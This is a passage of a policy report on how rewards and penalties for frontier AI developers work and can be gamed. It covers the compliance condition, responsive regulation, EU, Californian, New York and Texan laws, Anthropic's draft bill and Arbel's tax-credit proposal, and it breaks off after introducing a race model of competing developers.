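# Rewards and penalties for AI developers: how mixed compliance regimes work, how they are gamed, and whether they weaken commitment to safety

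## What a carrot-and-stick regime is and how it is meant to work

A carrot-and-stick regime rewards those who meet a requirement and penalizes those who don't. Tax offices, environmental agencies and welfare departments have long run such regimes, and some laws and proposals now do the same for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). An AI version might require a company to test each powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A company that ran the tests would receive a benefit such as a tax credit or fewer inspections, and one that skipped them would pay a fine or lose permission to release the model.

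Four parties have a stake in the arrangement. The frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The regulator is the public body that sets the requirement and gives out the rewards and penalties. If it lacks the staff to examine a model itself, it may rely on an outside auditor, a private firm or institute that tests the model or inspects the developer's records. The public is harmed if the model helps someone make a toxin or break into a hospital's computers.

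Auditors have interests of their own. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private auditors of AI companies. One is a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. The other is a payment to every auditor, which the government takes back if it finds wrongdoing at a company that auditor oversees. The bounty is attractive while unsafe companies are common, but an auditor who lives on bounties earns less as the industry improves. The public is also in a weak position. The criminologist John Braithwaite argues, on his website's *responsive regulation* page, that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party, such as a consumer group or a trade union, takes part alongside the regulator and the business.

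### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

A developer pays the whole cost of a safety test but receives only part of the benefit. Economists call the part that goes to outsiders an externality. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI companies will underweight risks to society because those risks do not directly affect profit. Bryan and Teodoridis add that the first company to reach the market gains an advantage, which gives a company reason to race if it does not bear all the harm from a dangerous product.

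*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models why a developer may invest too little in preventing everyday commercial harms. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The damage to reputation falls on the agency, not the developer. The developer gains from a safer model only through the access fee, which it negotiates with each agency separately, and the agency keeps part of the value of the extra safety. The developer may therefore invest too little even to maximize the industry's total profit. The agencies would collectively gain by paying for more safety, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. The agencies themselves, competing with one another, generally invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit,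 so the shortfall is in the developer's investment.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and his main measure of welfare does not count direct harm to consumers from accidents. Nobody in such a market takes account of harm to people who never bought the product, and this harm would presumably widen the gap.

### The terms

A hypothetical rule might require developers to test every new model for its ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and to send the results to a regulator. A *reward* is a benefit a developer receives for complying, such as a tax credit that covers part of the testing. A *penalty* is a loss the regulator imposes for not complying, such as a fine or a blocked release. Withdrawing a benefit, such as a government contract, because tests are missing is also a penalty. *Recognition* is a non-monetary reward that improves a developer's reputation, such as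 a place on a public list of developers whose tests an auditor has confirmed.

Because the regulator cannot observe safety directly, it judges compliance by a *reported measure*, which may be a figure, a test score or a document. Under the invented rule, this might be the share of dangerous questions that the model refuses to answer in a standard test. *Gaming* means improving the reported measure without improving the safety it stands for. For example, the developer could train the model to refuse the exact questions on the test while it still answers reworded versions of them.

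*Intrinsic motivation* is willingness to do something for its own sake or because it is right, without outside reward or penalty. An engineer shows it by delaying a launch to investigate an odd result that no rule covers. *Crowding out* is a fall in that motivation caused by an outside reward or penalty. Once the tax credit takes effect, the engineer's team might come to see safety as a matter of qualifying for the credit, and stop investigating results that don't count towards it. The opposite, which economists call *crowding in*, can also happen, for example if the team takes the credit as a sign that its work matters.

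Gaming makes the measure diverge from the real state of the model while the incentive is in force. The effects of crowding out appear in work that the rule never covered, or after the incentive ends, and they can occur even when a developer reports every figure honestly.

### The compliance condition

The simplest analysis assumes a developer that cares only about its own gain. Write *c* for the cost of complying, *F* for the penalty, *p* for the chance that the regulator detects a breach and imposes the penalty, and *R* for the reward. A developer that complies ends up with *R* − *c*. A developer that does not comply expects to lose *p* × *F*. Complying is at least as good when

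*c* ≤ *p* × *F* + *R*

In words, the cost of compliance must be no more than the expected penalty plus the reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs 20 million dollars, the penalty is 90 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. The expected penalty is then 9 million dollars, so the reward must be at least 11 million. The table shows how the required reward changes when the regulator changes one of the other terms.

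| Invented case | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10% | $90 million | $9 million | $11 million |
| Better detection | 15% | $90 million | $13.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Larger penalty | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | none |
| No penalty | – | none | none | $20 million |

The condition makes the generous assumptions that the regulator never rewards a cheat or fines an honest company, and that the developer places no value on safety for its own sake. Models of gaming relax the first assumption, because a developer that can fake the reported measure may still collect the reward.

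The inequality also does not show whether the required conduct makes anyone safer. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of American nuclear power in the 1950s, when the government subsidised reactor research and liability insurance but raised the cost and regulatory risk of designs that were not already well advanced. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The incentives influenced companies as intended, but they favoured light water reactors, which came to dominate the world's nuclear industry although even at the time they did not look like the most promising design for efficiency or safety.

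### The case for mixing

The less likely a violation is to be detected, the larger the fine needed to deter it. At a 10 per cent chance of being caught, a fine has to be ten times the cost of compliance to work on its own, and a small developer may be unable to pay it. With rewards, the regulator must pay every developer that complies, including any that would have complied without one, whereas a fine that deters everyone is never collected. In the base case, five compliant developers would receive 55 million dollars in total.

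Tsoy finds a similar trade-off using a different approach. In his model, fines and audits raise safety investment without public money, but they cut profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them, though it might recover part of the money by taxing the industry that benefits. His comparison makes penalties look better than they are because he assumes perfect enforcement, so no breach goes undetected.

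A company can also turn down a reward. A developer that expects to earn hundreds of millions from an early release may ignore a credit of 11 million, but it cannot lawfully ignore a statutory duty, at least in any country where it wants to keep selling. Rewards can in turn offset a weakness of duties, which is that a company under threat of a fine has reason to hide its problems. A company claiming a credit has to open its files to prove that it qualifies. Such disclosure matters more in AI than in most industries, since developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that frontier developers need close oversight if their systems cause large harms to others, and also that regulators must work collaboratively with these companies because they depend on them for expertise and information.

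Another argument for including rewards is that penalties can slow useful innovation. Bryan and Teodoridis warn that companies will innovate too little if liability is too strong, because they carry the losses from failed experiments without capturing all the gains from successful ones. In the race model from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2020), punishment also slows innovation in some conditions where rewards for safe developers do not.

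In their chapter of *Regulatory Theory* (2017), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair favour combining complementary instruments over using a single one, but they want as few as will do the job. A second instrument has to cover a weakness in the first.

Braithwaite doubts that regulators should rely on rewards as much as penalties. In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) he argues that rewards work in markets because rivals can usually enter and compete for them, so a firm does best by competing. Regulators mostly have no rivals, and a firm dealing with one is more likely to try to fix the outcome or game the rules. He also expects firms to resent control through rewards more than market discipline, and he concludes that punishment is the more useful tool for a regulator. The argument has some force in frontier AI, where a handful of companies would deal with one national authority.

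### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory of how to combine the two comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*. They wanted to settle a dispute between people who thought businesses obey only when punished and people who thought persuasion was enough. They argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. They draw the steps as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice and negotiation. Above it come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence to operate and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. When the company reforms, the regulator moves back down.

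Ayres and Braithwaite draw part of the reasoning from John Scholz's game theory work on enforcement. The regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly. The company is tempted to cheat, and the regulator is tempted to punish a company that has cooperated. Scholz found that a strategy called tit-for-tat does well in such a game. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it at once, and forgives it as soon as it complies again. In the worked example, a regulator that responds to a first breach by raising the chance of detection from 10 to 25 per cent lifts the expected penalty to 22.5 million dollars. This is more than compliance costs, and the regulator pays no reward.

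The rest of the reasoning concerns motives. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He often saw nursing home managers agree to costly improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and some said they did so because it was the law. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that such accounts can be self-flattering, and the fieldwork could not measure how common each motive was. But it is evidence against assuming, as the compliance condition does, that every company only calculates. If some managers act from responsibility, opening with a threat insults them and may weaken the motive that the regulator needs. But a regulator that never threatens will be exploited by the managers who do calculate.

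Escalation also makes threats believable. A regulator whose only penalty is closure will rarely dare to use it, and companies know this. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a broadcasting authority whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air. In the terms of the condition, *F* is enormous and *p* is close to zero. An AI regulator that could only ban a model on which millions of people rely might have the same problem. Their supporting evidence is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group with very large powers that hardly ever used them, but the data were not enough to tell whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

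In the original pyramid, rewards are mainly forgiveness and lighter supervision. Braithwaite and his colleagues later added a second pyramid, of supports, so that regulators would build on what the best companies do well and bring the others closer to that standard.

Tit-for-tat needs repeated dealings, since a company that will never meet the regulator again can cheat without facing later penalties. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that newer models overtake the best ones every year, so a developer's profits depend on a stream of future approvals, which gives it good reason to behave well in front of the regulator. But escalation responds to failures that have already happened, and if a single release enabled a mass-casualty attack, tougher penalties afterwards would come too late to prevent the harm. Braithwaite allows for this to some extent. His chapter in *Regulatory Theory* treats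 the preference for dialogue as a presumption that compelling reasons can override, and his example is a hostage-taker who has killed once and threatens to kill again.

### Two worries and the evidence on them

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that heavy punishment leads companies to exploit loopholes and the state to write ever more specific rules to close them. They wrote that it also wears away the goodwill of people who would have complied anyway. Proposals to reward and penalize AI developers raise similar concerns. Developers may improve the reported measure without making their models safer, and the incentives may displace the commitment to safety that some developers, or some of their staff, already have.

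No single kind of evidence can answer either question. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about costs, detection and rivalry, and can reveal that an appealing policy backfires, but they cannot show that the assumptions fit a real company. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one reward or fine on motivation because the experimenter decides who receives it, but their subjects are mostly individuals playing for small stakes. Trials of welfare-to-work programmes, which combine help in finding a job with benefit cuts for people who do not take part, test mixed regimes in real life and at scale, but on people with far less power than a technology company.

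Studies of public bodies and contractors working to targets are more relevant to the gaming problem, because these organisations report on their own performance. Research on companies under safety and environmental incentives is more relevant still, but firms often choose whether to join such schemes, and the careful ones may be the first to sign up. The record of AI developers bears most directly on both questions, but it is short, much of it comes from the developers' own documents, and it includes no comparable group of developers that worked without the incentives.

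## Rewards and penalties in AI laws, agreements and proposals

Of the rules governments had adopted for frontier developers by late November 2026, the European Union's come closest to a mixed regime of rewards and penalties. The main American state laws impose duties and fine developers who breach them, but offer almost nothing for compliance. Several proposals would pay or honour developers without penalizing anyone. Some lawmakers have also tried to give legal protection to companies that follow a standard, but the most generous bill, in California, lost that provision before it became law.

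### Fines and a code of practice in the European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) requires most companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Suppliers of the most capable models must also test for risks that could spread across the European market, reduce the ones they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

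Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a supplier that breaks these duties, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a supplier that refuses the Commission access to a model or gives it misleading information. The Commission has held this power since August 2026. The maximum grows with the developer's turnover, from 15 million euros at a turnover of 500 million to 600 million at 20 billion.

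The reward comes through the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Until European standards replace the Code, signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties, while other companies must show this by other adequate means. The Commission has told suppliers that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and that other companies may receive more requests for information. Under Article 101, it must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

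A signatory gets more predictable supervision and perhaps a smaller fine, but not immunity. The Act sets no percentage discount, so a developer cannot predict how much signing would reduce a fine. Article 101 also refers to commitments a company has made, but does not require the company to have kept them. The Commission would presumably give little credit to a company that signed the Code and ignored it, but the wording leaves this to the Commission's judgement.

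Developers show that they follow the Code's safety chapter mostly through documents. The chapter asks for a *safety framework*, which states the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and a report on each model. The Commission's AI Office reads both. Most of the large American developers signed in 2025, but xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused altogether, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission held that signing would reduce both uncertainty and paperwork. Meta's refusal suggests that the reward for signing is too small or too vague to persuade every company.

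Article 57 offers firmer protection through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes where companies develop or test products before selling them, with guidance from the regulator. Regulators cannot impose administrative fines for breaking the Act on a company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith, although the company must still compensate anyone it harms. The company also receives a report at the end that it can use as evidence of compliance.

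This does pair a reward with a penalty, but frontier developers gain little from entering a sandbox because their general-purpose models need no prior approval. The sandboxes are for finished AI systems, such as a recruitment tool that must pass a conformity check before sale.

### Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

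Each developer thus writes much of the standard by which the state judges it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this division of labour. Its reasoning is that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims and the evidence informs later rules. But a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less. A developer whose framework commits it to halt a release at a stated test score risks a fine if it goes ahead anyway, while one whose framework only commits it to consider suitable measures risks very little. The guide lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how well the law works.

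New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, describes fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology groups called on the governor to veto it. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill had no clear rationale and would bring no concrete public benefit. Another spent more than 100,000 dollars on digital ads against this and other New York bills.

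Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists lower penalties and a new oversight office among the agreed changes. The maximum fine is now 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, and the final text has no release ban. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's law but a much shorter deadline for disclosing incidents, 72 hours.

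The release ban would have given the state more power to stop a dangerous release. But it would also have given developers a stronger reason to design tests that reveal less, because a company could not have released a model once its tests revealed a serious risk.

New York has put more effort into checking. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state office, DIGIT, will oversee the developers and that a research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help review the frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These bodies raise *p*, the chance of detection in the compliance condition.

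The fines are still small for the companies concerned. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, a 1 million dollar fine has an expected cost of 100,000 dollars. That may be enough to make a company publish a document, which is cheap, but it would not outweigh the cost of a month's delay to a product earning hundreds of millions of dollars.

Another New York bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would impose the same fines per day. PYMNTS, a payments news site, calculates that a repeat violation could cost 90 million dollars over 30 days. This happens to equal the penalty in the invented base case, which was too small to work without a reward. One advantage of daily fines is that a developer that hides a problem for longer owes more when the state finds out, provided the count starts when the breach begins. The bill would also require annual outside audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry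 out, and certification of the company's filings by a senior officer. It would apply to any developer that had spent more than 1 billion dollars on its models over three years.

Illinois has already passed a law, SB 315, that will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and repeats much of California's SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill drew almost unanimous support although President Trump had threatened state AI laws. California considered audits too. Senator Scott Wiener included them in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and left them out of SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports Wiener's prediction that they could return under the next governor.

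None of the three laws rewards a developer for doing more than the minimum. SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but researchers would benefit from it whether or not any developer complied. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a reason to prefer transparency to detailed rules, but it does not settle whether transparency with small fines and no rewards will change what a developer does.

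### What California's verification law gives a developer

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deals with private bodies that check AI systems. An early version would have given developers a substantial reward for having their models certified. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to overcome that presumption. The certifying body could have withdrawn the certificate, and with it this protection, from a model that no longer met its requirements.

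Legislators removed the presumption and the certificates. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognizing "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. The agency must also state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, so a developer gains no official recognition from an audit.

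One benefit for developers remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore present the audit as evidence of care, and the court decides how much weight to give it. This is worth far less than a presumption, since a court might well have considered the audit anyway. The clause also refers only to whether an audit took place, not to whether the developer passed it, so an injured person could presumably use a critical report against the company.

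The audits became narrower during drafting. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version, a "covered audit" then included an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The signed definition covers only the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The earlier wording would have let developers prove that they exceeded the legal minimum, which rewards can encourage but fines cannot.

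The penalties in this part of Californian law apply to auditors. AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell covered audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer their cases to the Attorney General. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, though it also excludes auditors with interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

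Under SB 813, a verification organization may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule stops a company from buying a particular verdict, but an organization that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Virginia enacted a framework for independent verification organizations in April 2026, as Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) records. Five months later, the California governor's office still described California's two laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, Richard Ramos reported for a Californian broadcaster.

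### The safe harbour in Texas

A *safe harbour* is legal protection for a company that follows a stated standard. Texas House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, includes one. The law prohibits a short list of intentional abuses, such as building an AI system to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and he must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Fines range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have corrected to $200,000 for one it could not, plus daily fines if the conduct continues.

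The safe harbour protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through testing or outside feedback. It also covers violations found in an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the Generative AI Profile of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, whereas New York's original release ban might have discouraged them. But the company does the reviewing itself, and the profile recommends practices without setting a score that a model must reach, so a company could follow the steps on paper and learn little.

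The reward is small for a frontier developer, which is unlikely to build a model intending to cause one of the listed harms and so has little to fear from the law. Texas also runs a sandbox in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months while the state suspends certain rules, though not the bans in House Bill 149. Such schemes are uncommon. Of the state AI bills counted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 0.8 per cent were sandbox bills and 2.5 per cent were liability bills.

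### The White House accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The US federal government had no frontier AI statute by late November 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A signatory gains some public standing and risks embarrassment if an auditor's findings come out. These rewards and penalties are weak, though an outside audit could still bring problems to a board's attention.

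Federal practice may be harsher than the accord implies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which wants federal legislation, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Tam, however, describes the administration as largely favouring voluntary safeguards. If ARI is right, developers face the largest penalty available, a blocked release, and no measure for applying it has been reported. An unpublished standard is hard to game, but developers also cannot plan to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it fairly.

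Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from 5 November, explains that the bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators on a federal register would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

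The department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 1 billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then the department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts points out that no incident that leading developers have disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. The comparison is imperfect, because the test concerns foreseeable risk and not past damage, but it suggests that the department would seldom use the power, which was also the weakness of Ayres and Braithwaite's broadcasting authority.

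The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, and the White House has asked Congress for a national standard on similar grounds. But developers would get this benefit whether or not they complied, so it gives them no reason to comply. The burden of many state laws is also disputed. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, has cited about 1,200 state bills as evidence of a patchwork. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* counters with an Institute for Family Studies survey, which found that states enacted 276 AI laws between 2023 and 2025 and that only 33 of them regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. Frontier developers do face different incident-reporting deadlines in California and New York, but they could meet both by reporting within 72 hours. George Washington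 University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

Anthropic's text is an early private draft that competes with several bipartisan bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

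### Tax credits, purchasing and public ratings

In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) proposes a scheme made up almost entirely of rewards. He thinks mandates have little chance in a political climate that puts competition with China first. He and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal have designed a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the credit that American drug companies receive for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues that the drug credit changed which projects those companies chose, even though they were already rich. He expects a safety credit to do the same for AI developers, which have plenty of money but spend little of it on safety.

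He would also give buyers a credit, perhaps 10 per cent of what they pay, for using AI services that hold a safety certificate. This would give foreign developers that want American customers a reason to qualify, even though American regulators have little direct power over them. Developers with a strong safety record would get priority in government purchasing and quicker security clearances. A presidential medal and a public leaderboard would provide recognition.

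The main difficulty, which Arbel acknowledges, is that many safety tests largely track a model's general capability, so a company could claim a safety credit for work that mostly makes its product better. He replies that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense, especially given the damage to their reputation if anyone found out. He and Eyal also include outside checks in their design.

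This reply addresses fraud better than relabelling. A developer that already pays staff to make its model refuse dangerous requests could list their salaries as safety research, claim the credit honestly and change nothing. The government would be paying for safety work that would have happened anyway. It could reduce this waste by paying only for spending above a past level. It could also add a penalty to the credit through a *claw-back*, a rule for taking back a reward if the claim turns out to have been false.

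Arbel is more confident about prestige, which he thinks companies cannot easily fake. But a leaderboard position is still a reported measure, and a developer can train its model for the tests that determine the ranking. Arbel's evidence for recognition comes from two American programmes. The first is the Baldrige award for quality management. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned an analysis that estimated benefits of about 820 times the cost. The second is a federal scheme that gives safe workplaces a flag and a public listing. Its members have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry averages, but workplaces volunteer for the scheme and safe ones are the most likely to do so, so the gap does not show how much the flag achieved.

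He also argues that rewards would strengthen what he calls the internal safety faction at every American developer, and would build a culture in which people take care when nobody is watching. This amounts to a prediction of crowding in, but the article gives no direct evidence for it from AI companies.

Public ratings already provide some recognition without government involvement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades developers in areas such as risk assessment and governance. The panel bases its grades on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received.

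A poor grade hurts a developer only to the extent that customers, staff and investors care about it. A developer might also dismiss the grades as advocacy, because the Institute has called for limits on the industry. The Institute can reply that independent experts set the grades and that it publishes the evidence they used. A more lasting problem is that the panel can grade only what it sees, so a developer can raise its grade by disclosing more without making any model safer. The added disclosure is useful, but readers could easily mistake the higher grade for a sign of safer models.

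### Which regimes pair the two sides

The table compares the designs as they stood in late November 2026. Illinois shares a row with California because their duties are similar.

| Regime | Reward | Penalty | Reported measure | Checker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More predictable supervision; commitments count when the Commission sets a fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Safety framework, model reports | AI Office | Fining power since August 2026 |
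| EU sandboxes | No fines under the Act | Loss of that protection | Agreed plan | National authority | Part of the EU AI Act |
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315 | None | In California, up to $1 million a violation | Safety framework, incident reports | State bodies; in Illinois also auditors from 2028 | California in force; Illinois from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Safety framework, incident reports | DIGIT | In force from January 2027 |
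| RAISE Act 2.0 | None | Same sums per day | Also audits and certified filings | Also outside auditors | Bill |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit | None for developers; auditors can lose registration | Audit | Private auditors | Signed September 2026; criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 |
| Texas House Bill 149 | Defence for companies that find their own violations | $10,000 to $200,000, plus daily fines | Tests and internal reviews | Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
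| White House accord | Public standing | None in law | External audit | Outside auditor | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None tied to compliance | Court order against a model in extreme cases | Tests, safety plans, evaluators' reviews | Registered evaluators, Department of Commerce | Private draft |
| Arbel's proposal | Tax credits, purchasing priority, awards | None | Safety spending, certificates, rankings | Outside certifiers | Proposal |
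| AI Safety Index | High grade | Low grade | Public documents, survey answers | Expert panel | Published since 2024 |

The EU rules and the Texas law both combine rewards with penalties, though the Texas combination barely affects frontier developers. In the EU, the reward mainly reduces the burden of the penalty. No government yet pays a developer or buys more from it because its models are safer. This matters because much of the research on gaming and lost commitment concerns monetary rewards.

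In most rows the reported measure is a document that the developer writes. A state official can quickly see whether a framework exists but needs technical staff to judge whether it describes real precautions. Audits make this easier to judge if the auditor tests the model as well as reading the document. California's definition of an audit concerns internal controls and does not guarantee such testing.

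### Who writes the rules

Critics of these designs often object that developers have too much say in them. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment did not compromise the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico. AI companies have an obvious interest in a high threshold for blocking models and in replacing stricter state laws. New York's maximum fines fell to a tenth of the original figures after heavy lobbying, but the governor also wanted to match California's law, and the lobbying may not have decided the outcome.

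Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill contains "sensible policies" that the company has advocated openly since June. The draft would also bind Anthropic, and its testing and reporting duties go further than those in any federal statute now in force. A more general defence is that regulators cannot write workable rules without the companies' knowledge, as *From Principles to Rules* argued. This is a good reason to consult developers, but legislators can do so without accepting their thresholds.

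There are few independent experts. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one of their co-authors has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to their report has joined OpenAI, and another co-author now works for the Californian office that receives incident reports. The people who write the rules, check compliance and work for the developers may therefore be former colleagues, though this does not show that anyone's judgement was biased.

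SB 813 gives only a limited role to the third parties that Braithwaite wants as a guard against capture. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations separately, "as appropriate".

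## Models of rewards and penalties among competing AI developers

The compliance condition describes one developer deciding whether to follow one rule. Frontier developers also compete with each other, and a precaution that seems inexpensive on its own may make a developer lose its lead. Formal models can show when a reward or penalty fails because of competition, and when it makes matters worse.

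### The race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race model that much of the later work extends. Two developers compete over many rounds to be the first to reach a decisive AI capability. In each round, each developer chooses either SAFE, which means paying for precautions and advancing one step, or UNSAFE, which means paying nothing and advancing *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. If *s* is 1.5, a developer that always chooses UNSAFE finishes a race of 100 steps in 67 rounds. Each round also brings income from products already on sale, which the two developers split in proportion to their speed. The winner takes a much larger prize, which the two share if they tie.

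A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *d* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has won. If it plays UNSAFE in half of the rounds, the probability is *d*/2.

The developers choose strategies mainly by copying one another, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. They belong to a population, usually of 100, whose members race in pairs. Occasionally, a developer compares its average earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. In several of the simulations, a developer making this comparison has about a 73 per cent chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 points more per round than its own. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

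The table shows average earnings per round when *s* is 1.5, *d* is 60 per cent and the prize is worth 100 points for each round of a SAFE race. It leaves out product income and the cost of precautions, which are small by comparison.

| Strategy | Against a SAFE rival | Against an UNSAFE rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 50 | 0 |
| Always UNSAFE | 60 | 30 |

An UNSAFE developer always beats a SAFE one to the prize. Because it finishes sooner, the prize is worth 150 points per round, but it keeps the prize only 40 per cent of the time, so it averages 60. Two SAFE developers earn 50 points each and two UNSAFE ones earn 30 each, so a pair does better when both are SAFE. But in an evenly split population, SAFE developers average 25 points and UNSAFE ones 45, so the SAFE developers copy the UNSAFE ones.

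### Three zones of risk

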